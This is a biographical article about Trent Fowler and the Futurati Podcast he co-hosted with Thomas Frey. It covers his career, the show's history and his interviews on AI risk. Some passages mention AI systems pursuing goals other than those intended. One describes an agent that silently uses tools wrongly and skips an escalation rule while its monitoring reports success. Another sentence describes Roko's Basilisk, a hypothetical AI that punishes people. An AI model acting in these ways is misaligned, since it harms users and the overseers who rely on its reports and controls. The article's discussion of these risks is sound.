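# Trent Fowler, writer and co-host of the Futurati Podcast

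## Fowler's work as a teacher, writer, speaker and engineer

Trent Fowler is an American writer, speaker and data scientist. He hosted the Futurati Podcast, an interview show on technology and ideas, with the futurist Thomas Frey. He has also been a teacher, an engineer at cryptocurrency startups, and a developer relations worker, helping outside programmers use a company's products through documentation, tutorials and talks.

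His talks have covered AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the term "existential risk" in a March 2022 talk to any event that could destroy all the potential of the human species. The two subjects overlap only partly. A very powerful AI system with the wrong goals might cause such an event, but *AI risk can we thread the needle*, a talk from 2025, also deals with a future in which alignment succeeds and a few people use their obedient AI systems to take power permanently.

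Nearly everything on record about Fowler's career comes from three short biographies. Two are on the Futurati Podcast's website, one on a speaker page for people who book speakers and the other on a page introducing the hosts. The third is an author's note from Arize AI, a software company that publishes his articles. All three are promotional and undated. The two Futurati pages carry a 2021 copyright notice, and the speaker page's references to Web3 and the metaverse fit that year, but site owners often edit a page without updating the copyright notice.

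### Teaching and writing

The evidence that Fowler taught comes from promotional text on the speaker page. The description of his introductory talk on blockchain includes the phrase "former teacher" to support a promise that he can make a difficult subject simple. A sentence higher on the page attributes this skill to his years of writing, speaking and teaching, and gives quantum computing and economics as examples of what he can explain. Neither passage includes a school, a subject or the age of his students.

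Both Futurati biographies call Fowler an author, but neither gives a title, so the word could refer to a book or to essays. (The Colorado novelist Thomas A. Fowler is a different person.) Trent Fowler's only firmly dated piece of writing is a technical article for Arize, from the engineering side of his career. None of the three biographies mentions a degree or a university.

### Talks

According to Fowler's speaker page, the topics audiences most often request from him range from artificial intelligence and existential risk to cryptocurrencies and business strategy. The page offers three talks, one about quantum computing and two about blockchain. Blockchain is the technology behind bitcoin, in which many computers keep copies of a shared record of transactions so that no single party can secretly change it. None of the talks is about AI, which is odd if AI was among his most requested subjects.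 The most likely explanation is that companies were paying for advice about blockchain around 2021.

In his talk on quantum computing, Fowler argues that the technology, though young, will change business sooner than people expect. Quantum computers use the behavior of matter at very small scales to do certain calculations that would take an ordinary computer far too long. The advertisement for the talk gives no year or industry, so the prediction as advertised is too vague to check.

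His two blockchain talks fit together a little awkwardly. The description of the introductory talk includes the claim that blockchain is like a living organism and will redefine people's lives, but the talk has the more modest aim of explaining how the technology works, without jargon, so that the audience can ask its own questions. In the other talk, Fowler takes up the sceptic's question of whether blockchain is a solution in search of a problem. Enthusiasts had expected it to transform healthcare, agriculture, insurance and supply chains, but most of those uses had not arrived. The description doesn't include his answer, though it lists what blockchain will be able to do, and when, among the topics he will cover. His willingness to advertise the talk with that question suggests he is not simply promoting blockchain.

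Two people who heard Fowler speak at local events endorsed him. Stephen Coleman of Analyze Boulder, a data science meetup in Colorado, recalled that Fowler stayed calm through a technical fault on the organizers' side and answered a wide variety of questions clearly. Coleman did not say what the talk was about.

Wayne Radinsky, a software engineer, wrote the more useful endorsement. It describes several talks Fowler gave at the Boulder Future Salon, a local series of meetings about the future. His subjects included AI alignment and existential risks, the relation between technological change and society's institutions, and "STEMpunk". Attendees told Radinsky that the talks had changed how they thought about the future, and the organizers invited Fowler back.

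Radinsky's praise is less reliable because it appears on Fowler's own sales page. The list of subjects is more reliable, because Radinsky had little reason to invent it, and it is the clearest sign of Fowler's interest in AI risk outside the podcast. Radinsky gave no dates for the salon talks. Frey, in an endorsement on the same page, wrote that he began working with Fowler on the podcast in 2019. The talks could have come before or after that, so Fowler may have brought the subject to the show or picked it up there.

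The word "STEMpunk" joins STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) to the ending of "cyberpunk" and "steampunk", two kinds of science fiction. Radinsky used it without explaining it.

### Cryptocurrency startups and a quantum accelerator

Fowler's earliest recorded engineering work was in cryptocurrency. According to the speaker page, he worked at several early-stage startups, where he built infrastructure, did predictive analysis and dealt directly with customers and other teams. The page does not name the startups.

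Chitra Ragavan, a former NPR correspondent, wrote an endorsement for Fowler while she was chief strategy officer of Elementus, a blockchain analytics company that traces money through public records of cryptocurrency transactions. She said she turned to him whenever she needed to understand an obscure point about blockchain, cryptocurrency or data science. Her endorsement is good evidence that someone in the industry valued his explanations, but it isn't evidence that he worked for Elementus, since a friend or client could have written the same thing as a colleague. Fowler had also given his introductory talk to a well-known blockchain analytics company that the advertisement doesn't name. If that company was Elementus, Ragavan may have known him only as a visiting speaker.

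His quantum computing talk drew on a different job, helping Techstars set up an accelerator for quantum computing startups in Colorado. Techstars runs accelerators in many cities and industries. Each one takes in a group of young companies for a few months and gives them some money, advice from experienced founders and introductions to investors, usually in return for a share of each business. The speaker page doesn't give a year for this work or describe Fowler's role, which could have been anything from advising on the project to running it.

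### Machine learning and developer relations

The podcast's introduction to its hosts describes Fowler differently, as a machine learning engineer with experience in crypto assets, agriculture and real estate. The speaker page describes him as a data scientist, blockchain analyst and business strategist, and does not mention agriculture or real estate as parts of his career. Arize describes him as a data scientist who has spent the past eight years in developer relations, which neither of the other descriptions mentions.

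These accounts need not conflict. Data scientists analyze data to answer questions, machine learning engineers build systems that learn from it, and someone doing predictive analysis at a startup could fairly use either title. Developer relations might also describe some of the same years, since the job is largely explaining technical products to customers. The biographies differ because they were written for different readers. One presented him as a blockchain analyst to people booking a speaker on blockchain, while Arize was introducing him to programmers. The three descriptions can't be treated as successive stages of a career, from crypto to machine learning to developer relations, because the Arize biography is undated. The eight years it mentions therefore have no fixed beginning and may well include the cryptocurrency work.

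Fowler's most recent work in developer relations was for Cohere, according to Arize's account. Cohere, which makes AI models for businesses and governments, is Fowler's only employer or client in that field known by name. In spring 2026 the company released a speech recognition system and bought Reliant AI to reach customers in healthcare and drug development.

Some lessons on Cohere's website show what such work can produce. In September and October 2023, Luis Serrano, who led developer relations at Cohere, and Jay Alammar published several on the parts of a modern search system. The first covered keyword search, which finds documents containing the words of a query. The next covered dense retrieval, in which the system turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for documents whose numbers are close to those of the query. Others covered reranking, in which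 a model sorts the results by how well they fit the query, and using a language model to write an answer. Programmers who take these lessons learn general techniques and how to implement them with Cohere's products. The biography does not describe Fowler's own output for the company, which may have been quite different.

By Arize's account, he had the technical range for this work. The company lists the programming language Python, the database language SQL, the usual data science tools, some web development software, and TensorFlow, a toolkit for training neural networks. It also lists most major databases, including Snowflake, which companies use to analyze large amounts of data, and Neo4j, which stores information as a network of connections. This range fits someone who has to make a product work with whatever a customer already has. The list is less informative about how well he knew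 each tool, since it cites no project in which he used any of them.

Arize sells tools for finding out why AI systems go wrong after a company has put them to use. In Cerebral Valley's *Arize is expanding the field of AI observability*, one of its founders said that it launched in 2020 and that its customers included airlines, makers of packaged goods and credit card companies. The company started with older kinds of machine learning and has since moved to language models. APMdigest's *Arize AI Launches LLM Observability Tool* describes a product that scores a model's responses and groups similar prompts and responses together, so that engineers can see which kinds of request the model handles badly. They can then reword the model's instructions or train it further on the kinds of examples it fails on.

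Arize AI lists "8 top prompt testing & optimization tools (2026)" under Fowler's name, as a 23-minute read dated October 28, 2025. The article opens with an example of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using other software. The agent still returns HTTP 200, the code web servers send when a request succeeds, so ordinary monitoring software detects no problem. But it has begun to pick the wrong tools, pass them malformed instructions, and skip a rule about escalating cases that it followed a week earlier. The example is well chosen because a conventional program that breaks will often stop or report an error, whereas an agent can appear to work normally while doing the wrong thing. A developer who has not tested the agent's behavior may learn of the fault from a customer. Arize sells software for catching such faults, so the article is marketing as well as instruction, like much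 writing in developer relations.

It is also the latest dated work known to be his. Arize calls him a "Content Contributor", which could describe either a freelancer or a staff member, so his current employer is uncertain.

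## How the Futurati Podcast began and how long it ran

The Futurati Podcast is the best-documented part of Fowler's public career because its episodes are dated. The dates come from Frey's podcast feed, *FUTURATI PODCAST*, the public file that podcast apps read to list a show's episodes. The show was releasing episodes by October 2020, and its latest known episode appeared in March 2025. Most episodes are interviews with one guest and last about an hour.

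### Thomas Frey and the DaVinci Institute

Thomas Frey is a futurist, someone who studies and speaks about possible futures, often for paying clients. His clients have ranged from national banks to startups, according to the Futurati Podcast's introduction to its hosts. His organization, the DaVinci Institute, holds the copyright to the podcast's website. Michael Cushman, the managing director of the institute's consulting arm, was a guest on the show in February 2022.

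Frey seems to have owned the podcast. The feed lists him as its author and owner and gives a contact address belonging to the institute. The website's financial-advice disclaimer covers the institute, the podcast and Frey, but not Fowler. The notes to episodes 3 through 9 all end with Frey's website, email address and telephone number, so at first the show also helped to advertise his speaking business. Still, the show's description presents both men as hosts, though it gives Frey better billing by inviting listeners to join "renowned visionary Thomas Frey and Trent Fowler".

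The sources don't explain how the two met. They may well have met at a local event, since Fowler spoke at the Boulder Future Salon and Frey's telephone number had a Denver-area code. One of their first guests, the space researcher Brian Enke, also worked in Boulder.

### When the show started

Frey dated the partnership to 2019 in his endorsement on Fowler's speaker page, Futurati Podcast's *Trent Fowler*. The copyright line in the podcast's feed is dated 2020, and the website's is dated 2021. All three dates could be right if the men began planning or recording in 2019, released their first episodes in 2020 and put up the website in 2021.

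The episode dates suggest that the podcast was first released in 2020. Episode 3, with the product designer Brian Baker, and episode 4 both came out on October 6, 2020, and episodes 5, 6 and 7 came out on October 12. The two hosts had other work and would have struggled to record five long interviews in a week, so they had probably recorded some beforehand. Some of those recordings could date from 2019, but the novelist David Brin talked about life after Covid in episode 6, so that interview took place in 2020.

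The episode numbering makes it unlikely that the hosts removed an earlier run of episodes. The count had reached only 3 by October 6, so there could have been a 2019 season only if the hosts discarded it and restarted the numbering. They did change the numbers at least once. Episode 2, an interview with the AI researcher David Jilk, has a web address that labels it episode 1, so they probably added something before it later.

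Episode 37 is also missing, but episodes 36 and 38 came out exactly a week apart in June 2021, when the show was weekly. A numbering mistake is therefore more likely than a deleted interview.

The show changed hosting companies early on. Its first episodes link to Podbean, at an address containing Frey's name, and these links stop with episode 18, on January 29, 2021. The current feed is on Megaphone, which can also place ads in podcasts. The episode numbering continues without a break from before the move, though old episodes can get lost in such a change.

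### How the hosts divided the work

On the Futurati Podcast's speaker page, Frey describes questioning guests with Fowler every week and praises him for quickly seeing what a new technology could mean for industry and society. Frey wrote this to help Fowler get bookings, so it is poor evidence of how they divided the work.

The guest on episode 91, in June 2022, was Patri Friedman, who wants to build self-governing cities at sea. The episode's notes mistakenly include an instruction evidently meant for the audio editor. Its writer had missed the recording, warned that "Thomas doesn't take notes on errors", and suggested asking Frey whether there had been any bad ones. The writer was almost certainly Fowler. If so, Fowler usually kept a list of mistakes for the editor, while Frey did not, and Frey sometimes ran an interview without Fowler.

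Fowler also wrote at least some of the episode notes. In those for episode 100, he promises a lightning round "with me and Thomas". In the notes for episode 96, the writer recalls meeting the guest, Jack Ronaldi, through a bitcoin book club. The writer is probably Fowler, given his work in cryptocurrency, which would mean he found some of the guests himself.

Two other guests came from companies with ties to Fowler. Max Galka, the chief executive of Elementus, appeared in December 2021, and Elementus's strategy chief endorsed Fowler as a speaker. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, appeared in June 2024. The dates of Fowler's jobs are too uncertain to tell whether he met these guests through his work or the podcast helped him find work.

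Fowler had two episodes to himself. The first, in February 2022, was adapted from a talk on how blockchain works, presumably the introductory one he offered to companies. The second, in October 2022, appears to be a rebroadcast of his conversation about AI, consciousness and free will on the Cutting Edge Podcast. Frey had no episodes to himself from number 3 onward.

The hosts also recorded five episodes without a guest. Their subjects included the large number of Americans quitting their jobs in 2021, the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and ChatGPT, which they tried out while recording. For episode 100, in August 2022, they looked back at their favorite interviews and turned on the cameras for the first time, but forgot to press record for the first 35 minutes.

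### Output and length

The table below covers episodes 3 through 172. The median length is that of the middle episode when a year's episodes are ordered from shortest to longest. The last two columns are approximate because they depend on judging each episode's main subject from its title and notes.

| Year | Episodes | Median length | Mainly cryptocurrency or blockchain | Mainly AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
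| 2020 (from October 6) | 8 | 58 minutes | 0 | 2 |
| 2021 | 56 | 62 minutes | 6 | 6 |
| 2022 | 51 | 60 minutes | 20 | 3 |
| 2023 | 30 | 48 minutes | 4 | 12 |
| 2024 | 23 | 62 minutes | 4 | 10 |
| 2025 | 1 | 53 minutes | 0 | 0 |

The show was weekly, as Frey described it, for only part of this period. In 2020 the hosts released episodes irregularly, with 19 days between episodes 8 and 9 and about a month between episodes 9 and 10. From January 22, 2021, to February 7, 2023, they kept a weekly schedule, releasing 107 episodes and never going more than eleven days without one. They usually released episodes on Fridays until the summer of 2022 and on Tuesdays after that.

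In February 2023 they switched to an episode every two weeks, except in April, when they released four weekly episodes. They also shortened the interviews for a time. Many episodes from autumn 2022 to summer 2023 last 40 to 50 minutes, though the longest of all, a 98-minute conversation with the AI safety educator Rob Miles, dates from July 2023. By the end of that year, episodes normally lasted an hour again.

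An episode's release date can be well after the date of the conversation. The audio files for episodes 138 through 141 all have time stamps from July 20, 2023, but the hosts released them one at a time between August 1 and September 12. A guest's remarks about current events may therefore have been weeks or months old when listeners heard them.

### Subjects and guests

Frey's feed lists artificial intelligence, cryptocurrencies, space exploration, quantum computing, biotechnology and other topics of interest to futurists. The hosts covered all five named fields. About ten episodes deal mainly with space, from asteroid mining to tourism, and about seven with quantum computing. Fewer deal with biotechnology, including a 2022 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu on genetic engineering and intelligence.

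The podcast's balance between cryptocurrency and AI changed a great deal. None of the first 54 episodes was mainly about cryptocurrency. The first that was, an interview with the investor Seth Levine, came out in October 2021, near the peak of that year's boom in bitcoin's price. In 2022, cryptocurrency took up about two-fifths of the show. Guests argued that bitcoin could become a global reserve currency, support renewable energy or strengthen American national security, while the security researcher Scott Ruoti discussed what blockchain was good for, a question Fowler also addressed in one of his own talks.

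AI became the podcast's main subject in 2023. The hosts released far fewer episodes that year than the year before, but the number about AI rose from about three to about twelve. The most likely reason is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The hosts devoted an episode to it two months later. They had already covered AI before it became popular. Their interview with Jilk was among their first, and in January 2021 they spoke to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy about AI safety.

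Much of the rest of the show was about how societies work. Guests discussed charter cities (new cities with their own laws), education policy, the reliability of scientific research and the causes of the Industrial Revolution. Several favored free markets, including the economists George Selgin and Bryan Caplan and the biochemist Terence Kealey, who argues that governments need not fund science. The weekly schedule also let the hosts respond to news. On March 4, 2022, eight days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they released an interview about it with the sociologist Samo Burja, and the following week another with the geopolitical analyst Velina Tchakarova.

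The Futurati Podcast's introduction to its hosts includes a broader claim, that they also interviewed experts in poetry, history, philosophy and psychology. The guest list bears this out, though more strongly for some fields than others:

- **Poetry** has the thinnest support. Frederick Turner, a poet who also studies complex systems, appeared in March 2021. Jilk returned in October 2024 to discuss his epic poem about the first AI with fully human-level intelligence.
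- **History** is better represented. Thomas Moynihan studies how people came to think about human extinction, and Anton Howes is a historian of invention.
- **Philosophy** includes Peter Langland-Hassan on imagination and Gregory Salmieri on Aristotle. Two other philosophers, Troy Cross and Andrew Bailey, came to talk about bitcoin.
- **Psychology** includes Gena Gorlin, a psychologist who studies ambition, and two interviews with the writer Steven Kotler about "flow", the state of being completely absorbed in a task.

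These guests were a small minority, and many of them discussed technology or the future anyway. The claim fairly describes the show's range, but a randomly chosen episode was much more likely to be about bitcoin or AI than about poetry.

Several guests came back for a second interview. Besides Jilk, Kotler, Burja and Tchakarova, they included Brad Templeton, who has worked on digital rights and self-driving cars, and David Shapiro, who makes videos about AI. Some had an obvious reason to return, such as a new book or the war in Ukraine.

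### The latest episode

After the podcast switched to an episode every two weeks, the hosts kept that pace with little variation through 2024, so the show did not fade out gradually. Episode 171, in which the writer Roger Huang discussed bitcoin and China, came out on schedule on November 5.

Episode 172 came out four months later, on March 6, 2025. The guest was Andy Hines, a futurist who had spent ten years researching a book on what might come after capitalism. He described three possible futures, one of them an age of abundance created by technology. The episode's audio file is time-stamped the day of release, while the files for episodes 170 and 171 date from about a month and two weeks before release, respectively. The hosts had probably run out of finished interviews by then. The episode notes contain no farewell or mention of a break.

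A copy of the feed stored in June 2026 contained no newer episodes. The fifteen-month gap was far longer than any earlier one, so the feed was at least dormant by then. Frey and Fowler may have ended the podcast, paused it or moved it elsewhere.

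## Fowler's interviews on AI and existential risk

Fowler had followed the debate over AI safety for about ten years before interviewing many of the people in it. OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 prompted him to seek them out, and he planned to give the subject more time if audience figures showed that people valued it. Between April and October he released interviews with Jeffrey Ladish, Zvi Mowshowitz, Rob Miles and Quintin Pope.

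Fowler's part in the AI episodes is clearest in these four. For most of the others, Frey's feed gives little more than a title and a short guest biography, so readers can rarely tell what the guest argued or which host asked what. Many titles are questions, which the hosts may have posed only to start a discussion.

### The proposed pause of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Futurati Podcast's *Applying the 'security mindset' to AI and x-risk* describes supporters who hoped the letter would make people take the dangers seriously, and opponents who thought the fears were overblown and called the signers Luddites.

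Ladish, the first of the four guests, is a security researcher. According to Foresight Institute Podcast's *AI Threat Models, Hacking, Deception, and Manipulation*, he helped build the information security program at the AI company Anthropic before starting the organization Palisade. He told Fowler that companies had compelling reasons to be cautious in building future models. The "security mindset" in the interview's title is the habit of asking how a system could fail, or how an attacker could break it, instead of checking only that it works in normal use. They also discussed the financial incentives to build AI systems that pursue goals, and whether anyone could predict a sudden jump in a model's abilities. The second question matters for a pause because a company can't count on stopping just before a jump it doesn't foresee.

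Mowshowitz, who had been a trader, the head of a medical startup and a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, appeared a week later, on April 18. Fowler had invited him on after reading his long analysis of the letter. *Should we halt progress in AI?* (Fowler, 2023) presents their conversation as a series of questions and answers. These are notes rather than a transcript, and Fowler seldom states whose opinion he is recording, but most of the answers are presumably Mowshowitz's.

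Mowshowitz complained that the letter conflated near-term disruption, such as faked videos and lost jobs, with the longer-term threat from AI systems that have the wrong goals. He thought the organizers had combined the two deliberately to attract more signatures.

Fowler asked about lessons from earlier episodes. The obvious one was nuclear weapons, which leaders built partly because they feared other countries would build them first. Efforts to limit their spread had worked moderately well, though the weapons still threatened humanity. An agreement on AI looked easier in some respects. Only a few companies could build the most advanced systems, all of them employed people who took the dangers somewhat seriously, and they could make plenty of money from their existing models. Even a pause that achieved little would give them practice cooperating before a real emergency.

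Fowler then asked whether the companies were "actually going to slow down". The answer was that they probably weren't, though some things might restrain them. OpenAI had held back GPT-4 for months, and DeepMind and Anthropic had begun with an explicit commitment to safety. Concern for public relations had probably also influenced the companies' use of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. This training had made the models less creative. Training had become so expensive, and further gains so uncertain, that some companies might welcome an excuse to stop.

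The next objection was that a pause would let China catch up. Mowshowitz thought six months was far too short for that, because American export controls and the Communist Party's heavy-handed control had left Chinese companies well behind. He also doubted that China wanted a race. He thought it needed advanced AI mainly because other countries had it, so it might well support a halt. He was guessing at the Chinese government's motives, since no one had yet asked it. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have since narrowed the gap.

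Fowler also asked whether companies that paused would fall behind. Mowshowitz expected a moratorium to delay GPT-5 by less than six months, because researchers could spend the time studying GPT-4 and building tools for it. The companies never adopted the moratorium, so no one can check his estimate.

When Fowler asked whether he was hopeful, Mowshowitz said he broadly was. He said that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities, would not have caught that model's failures, but that evaluators now had more experience. People were also trying to turn language models into agents, and he expected the failures of these weak early versions to be instructive.

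In 2026, Mowshowitz was still discussing possible agreements to slow AI, this time with Nathan Labenz, another Futurati Podcast guest. In Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, he called the situation both a total victory and a total defeat for LessWrong, an online forum whose members had worried about AI long before most people.

Fowler asked Mowshowitz short, practical questions. Several raised standard objections to a pause, though he may not have held these objections himself, and he did not express disagreement with the answers.

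### Evolution as a warning about AI

Futurati Podcast's *Evolution, values, and AI Safety* introduces an argument that many people worried about AI make from human history. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more offspring, but it eventually produced people with general intelligence, who could pursue goals that didn't help them have more descendants. Contraception is the usual example. By analogy, a company might train an AI system to do what people want, but the system might pursue a quite different goal once it became capable enough.

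Pope, then a computer science graduate student at Oregon State University, rejected the analogy, saying that natural selection offers no real clues to how future AI systems will behave. The interviewer introduces the conversation in the first person and was almost certainly Fowler, who shared it online as his own. Pope had helped develop "shard theory", an attempt to explain human values as the result of simple kinds of learning, so he may have thought that learning within a person's lifetime was a better comparison than evolution. The introduction doesn't give his reasons.

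Fowler had talked about some of this with Miles in July. Engineers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Natural selection changes brains only indirectly, through which animals reproduce. They discussed why the two processes may not be much alike, and why the difference would still be no reason to relax, since uncertainty about what a powerful technology will do is not evidence that it is safe.

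Pope's objection therefore weakens the case for concern only as far as that case depends on evolution. One of Miles's other arguments was that it might not matter whether training produces goal-seeking systems by accident, because people would build them on purpose as soon as they could. People have since done so, and several companies now sell agents that carry out tasks for their users.

Miles and Fowler also discussed possible remedies, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a network performs. In December 2023, another guest, the video maker David Shapiro, discussed his own proposed solution, which he called "heuristic imperatives".

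Two other interviews dealt with questions that underlie alignment. In February 2024, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel discussed alignment and the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI will keep getting more capable as companies give it more data and computing power. In May, John Wentworth, an independent researcher, talked about how minds form concepts and what makes something an agent.

### Routes to AGI

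Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. The show's plainest claim about AGI is the title of Johannes Jaeger's April 2024 episode, "Algorithms won't get us to AGI". Jaeger, an evolutionary biologist and philosopher, was leading a project at the University of Vienna on the differences between machines and living things. Frey's feed doesn't include Jaeger's argument, but given his research, he probably thought organisms can do something no program can.

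His claim is hard to judge without knowing what he would have counted as AGI. By the definition above, ordinary algorithms have made a lot of progress since he spoke.

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, approached the subject through games. He designs game levels, maps and rules with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidates, keep the best and vary them again. He appeared on the show in September 2024, when he was about to publish a book on AGI. The title of his episode is a question about whether games are the key to building AGI, which suggests that people might be able to build it. Jaeger and Togelius never debated each other on the show, so readers can only infer any disagreement between them from their episode titles and research.

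Jilk's second interview, the following month, was about his epic poem, *Epoch*, a work of fiction. He had founded eCortex, an early company in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), and had worked on models of the mind for a research agency of the American intelligence services. Despite his technical background, the episode's description does not present the poem as a forecast.

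Two guests with engineering backgrounds talked about the AI of the time. On November 22, 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Steve Kommrusch, who worked on systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, discussed the state of AI and whether people should fear it. In 2024, Nick Frosst of Cohere explained what makes generative AI so powerful. He had been the first employee at AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Google laboratory in Toronto.

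### Existential risk and government by AI

James Norris appeared in August 2024 to discuss "existential risk, existential hope, and the secrets to winning at life". He helped start a global series of conferences for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The rest of his biography in Frey's feed covers businesses and self-improvement and does not mention AI.

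The show also covered existential risks other than AI. An early guest, Danica Remy, talked about protecting the Earth from asteroids. In July 2022 the economist Robin Hanson discussed pandemics, falling populations and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of aliens. One of Hanson's ideas, the "great filter", is that humans see no aliens because some obstacle stops nearly all life from spreading through space. If that obstacle is still ahead of humanity, it will probably stop humans too.

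Roko Mijic appeared on the podcast in a September 2024 episode titled "Should we put AI in charge of governance?" He has written a great deal about AI safety and is best known for "Roko's Basilisk", a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help to create it. Some people call the idea dangerous to know about, since only those who have heard of it would have reason to fear punishment. The episode's description does not include Mijic's answer to the question in the title.

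### Work and society

In a January 2023 episode, Fowler and Frey asked whether ChatGPT would take all the jobs. That November, the economist Peter St Onge considered whether AI would replace humans. He worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, and drew on the Austrian School of economics, which generally favors free markets.

Other guests discussed AI in particular occupations. Matt Genovese, who runs a software design company, described how AI was changing programming. Emiliano De Laurentiis had put chatbots into educational software in the 1980s and was now helping experts create robot tutors. Both men had products to promote, which gave them a reason to stress what AI could do.

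Labenz's interview in July 2024 was broader. He founded Waymark, a company that uses AI to make marketing videos, and his podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, covers AI's effects on work and culture.

### Views Fowler stated as his own

Fowler was the guest in episode 108, released in October 2022. According to Futurati Podcast's *Are we close to a technological singularity?*, he met several critics of the singularity, a predicted point at which technology changes so much that present ways of understanding the world stop working. The conversation came from a podcast associated with the Ayn Rand Center UK and also covered the risks of AI. Fowler's role suggests he took the idea more seriously than the critics did, but not that he expected a singularity soon.

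Fowler's clearest statements are two asides in his notes on the Mowshowitz interview, dated May 16, 2023. In one, he called the history of attempts to restrain dangerous technologies "a useful future research direction" and wrote that he might pursue it himself if he found the time. In the other, he speculated, very tentatively, that the growing experience of the people who test AI models "might lend credence to" a claim by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, that people will be able to learn from failures of alignment. That would require the early failures to be small enough to recover from.

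In these notes, Fowler gave no date for AGI, no estimate of the chance of catastrophe and no verdict of his own on the pause. He only hinted at his views on regulation. He posts on LessWrong as fowlertm, though he once said there that he was "not much of a LWer these days". A reader of his post *[Interview w/ Zvi Mowshowitz] Should we halt progress in AI?* recommended a reading list on technological restraint, while noting that Fowler seemed more interested in military strategy. Fowler replied that he was interested in both, and that writing on "private governance", in which private groups make and enforce rules without the state, might also be relevant, though he was only "vaguely aware" of that literature.
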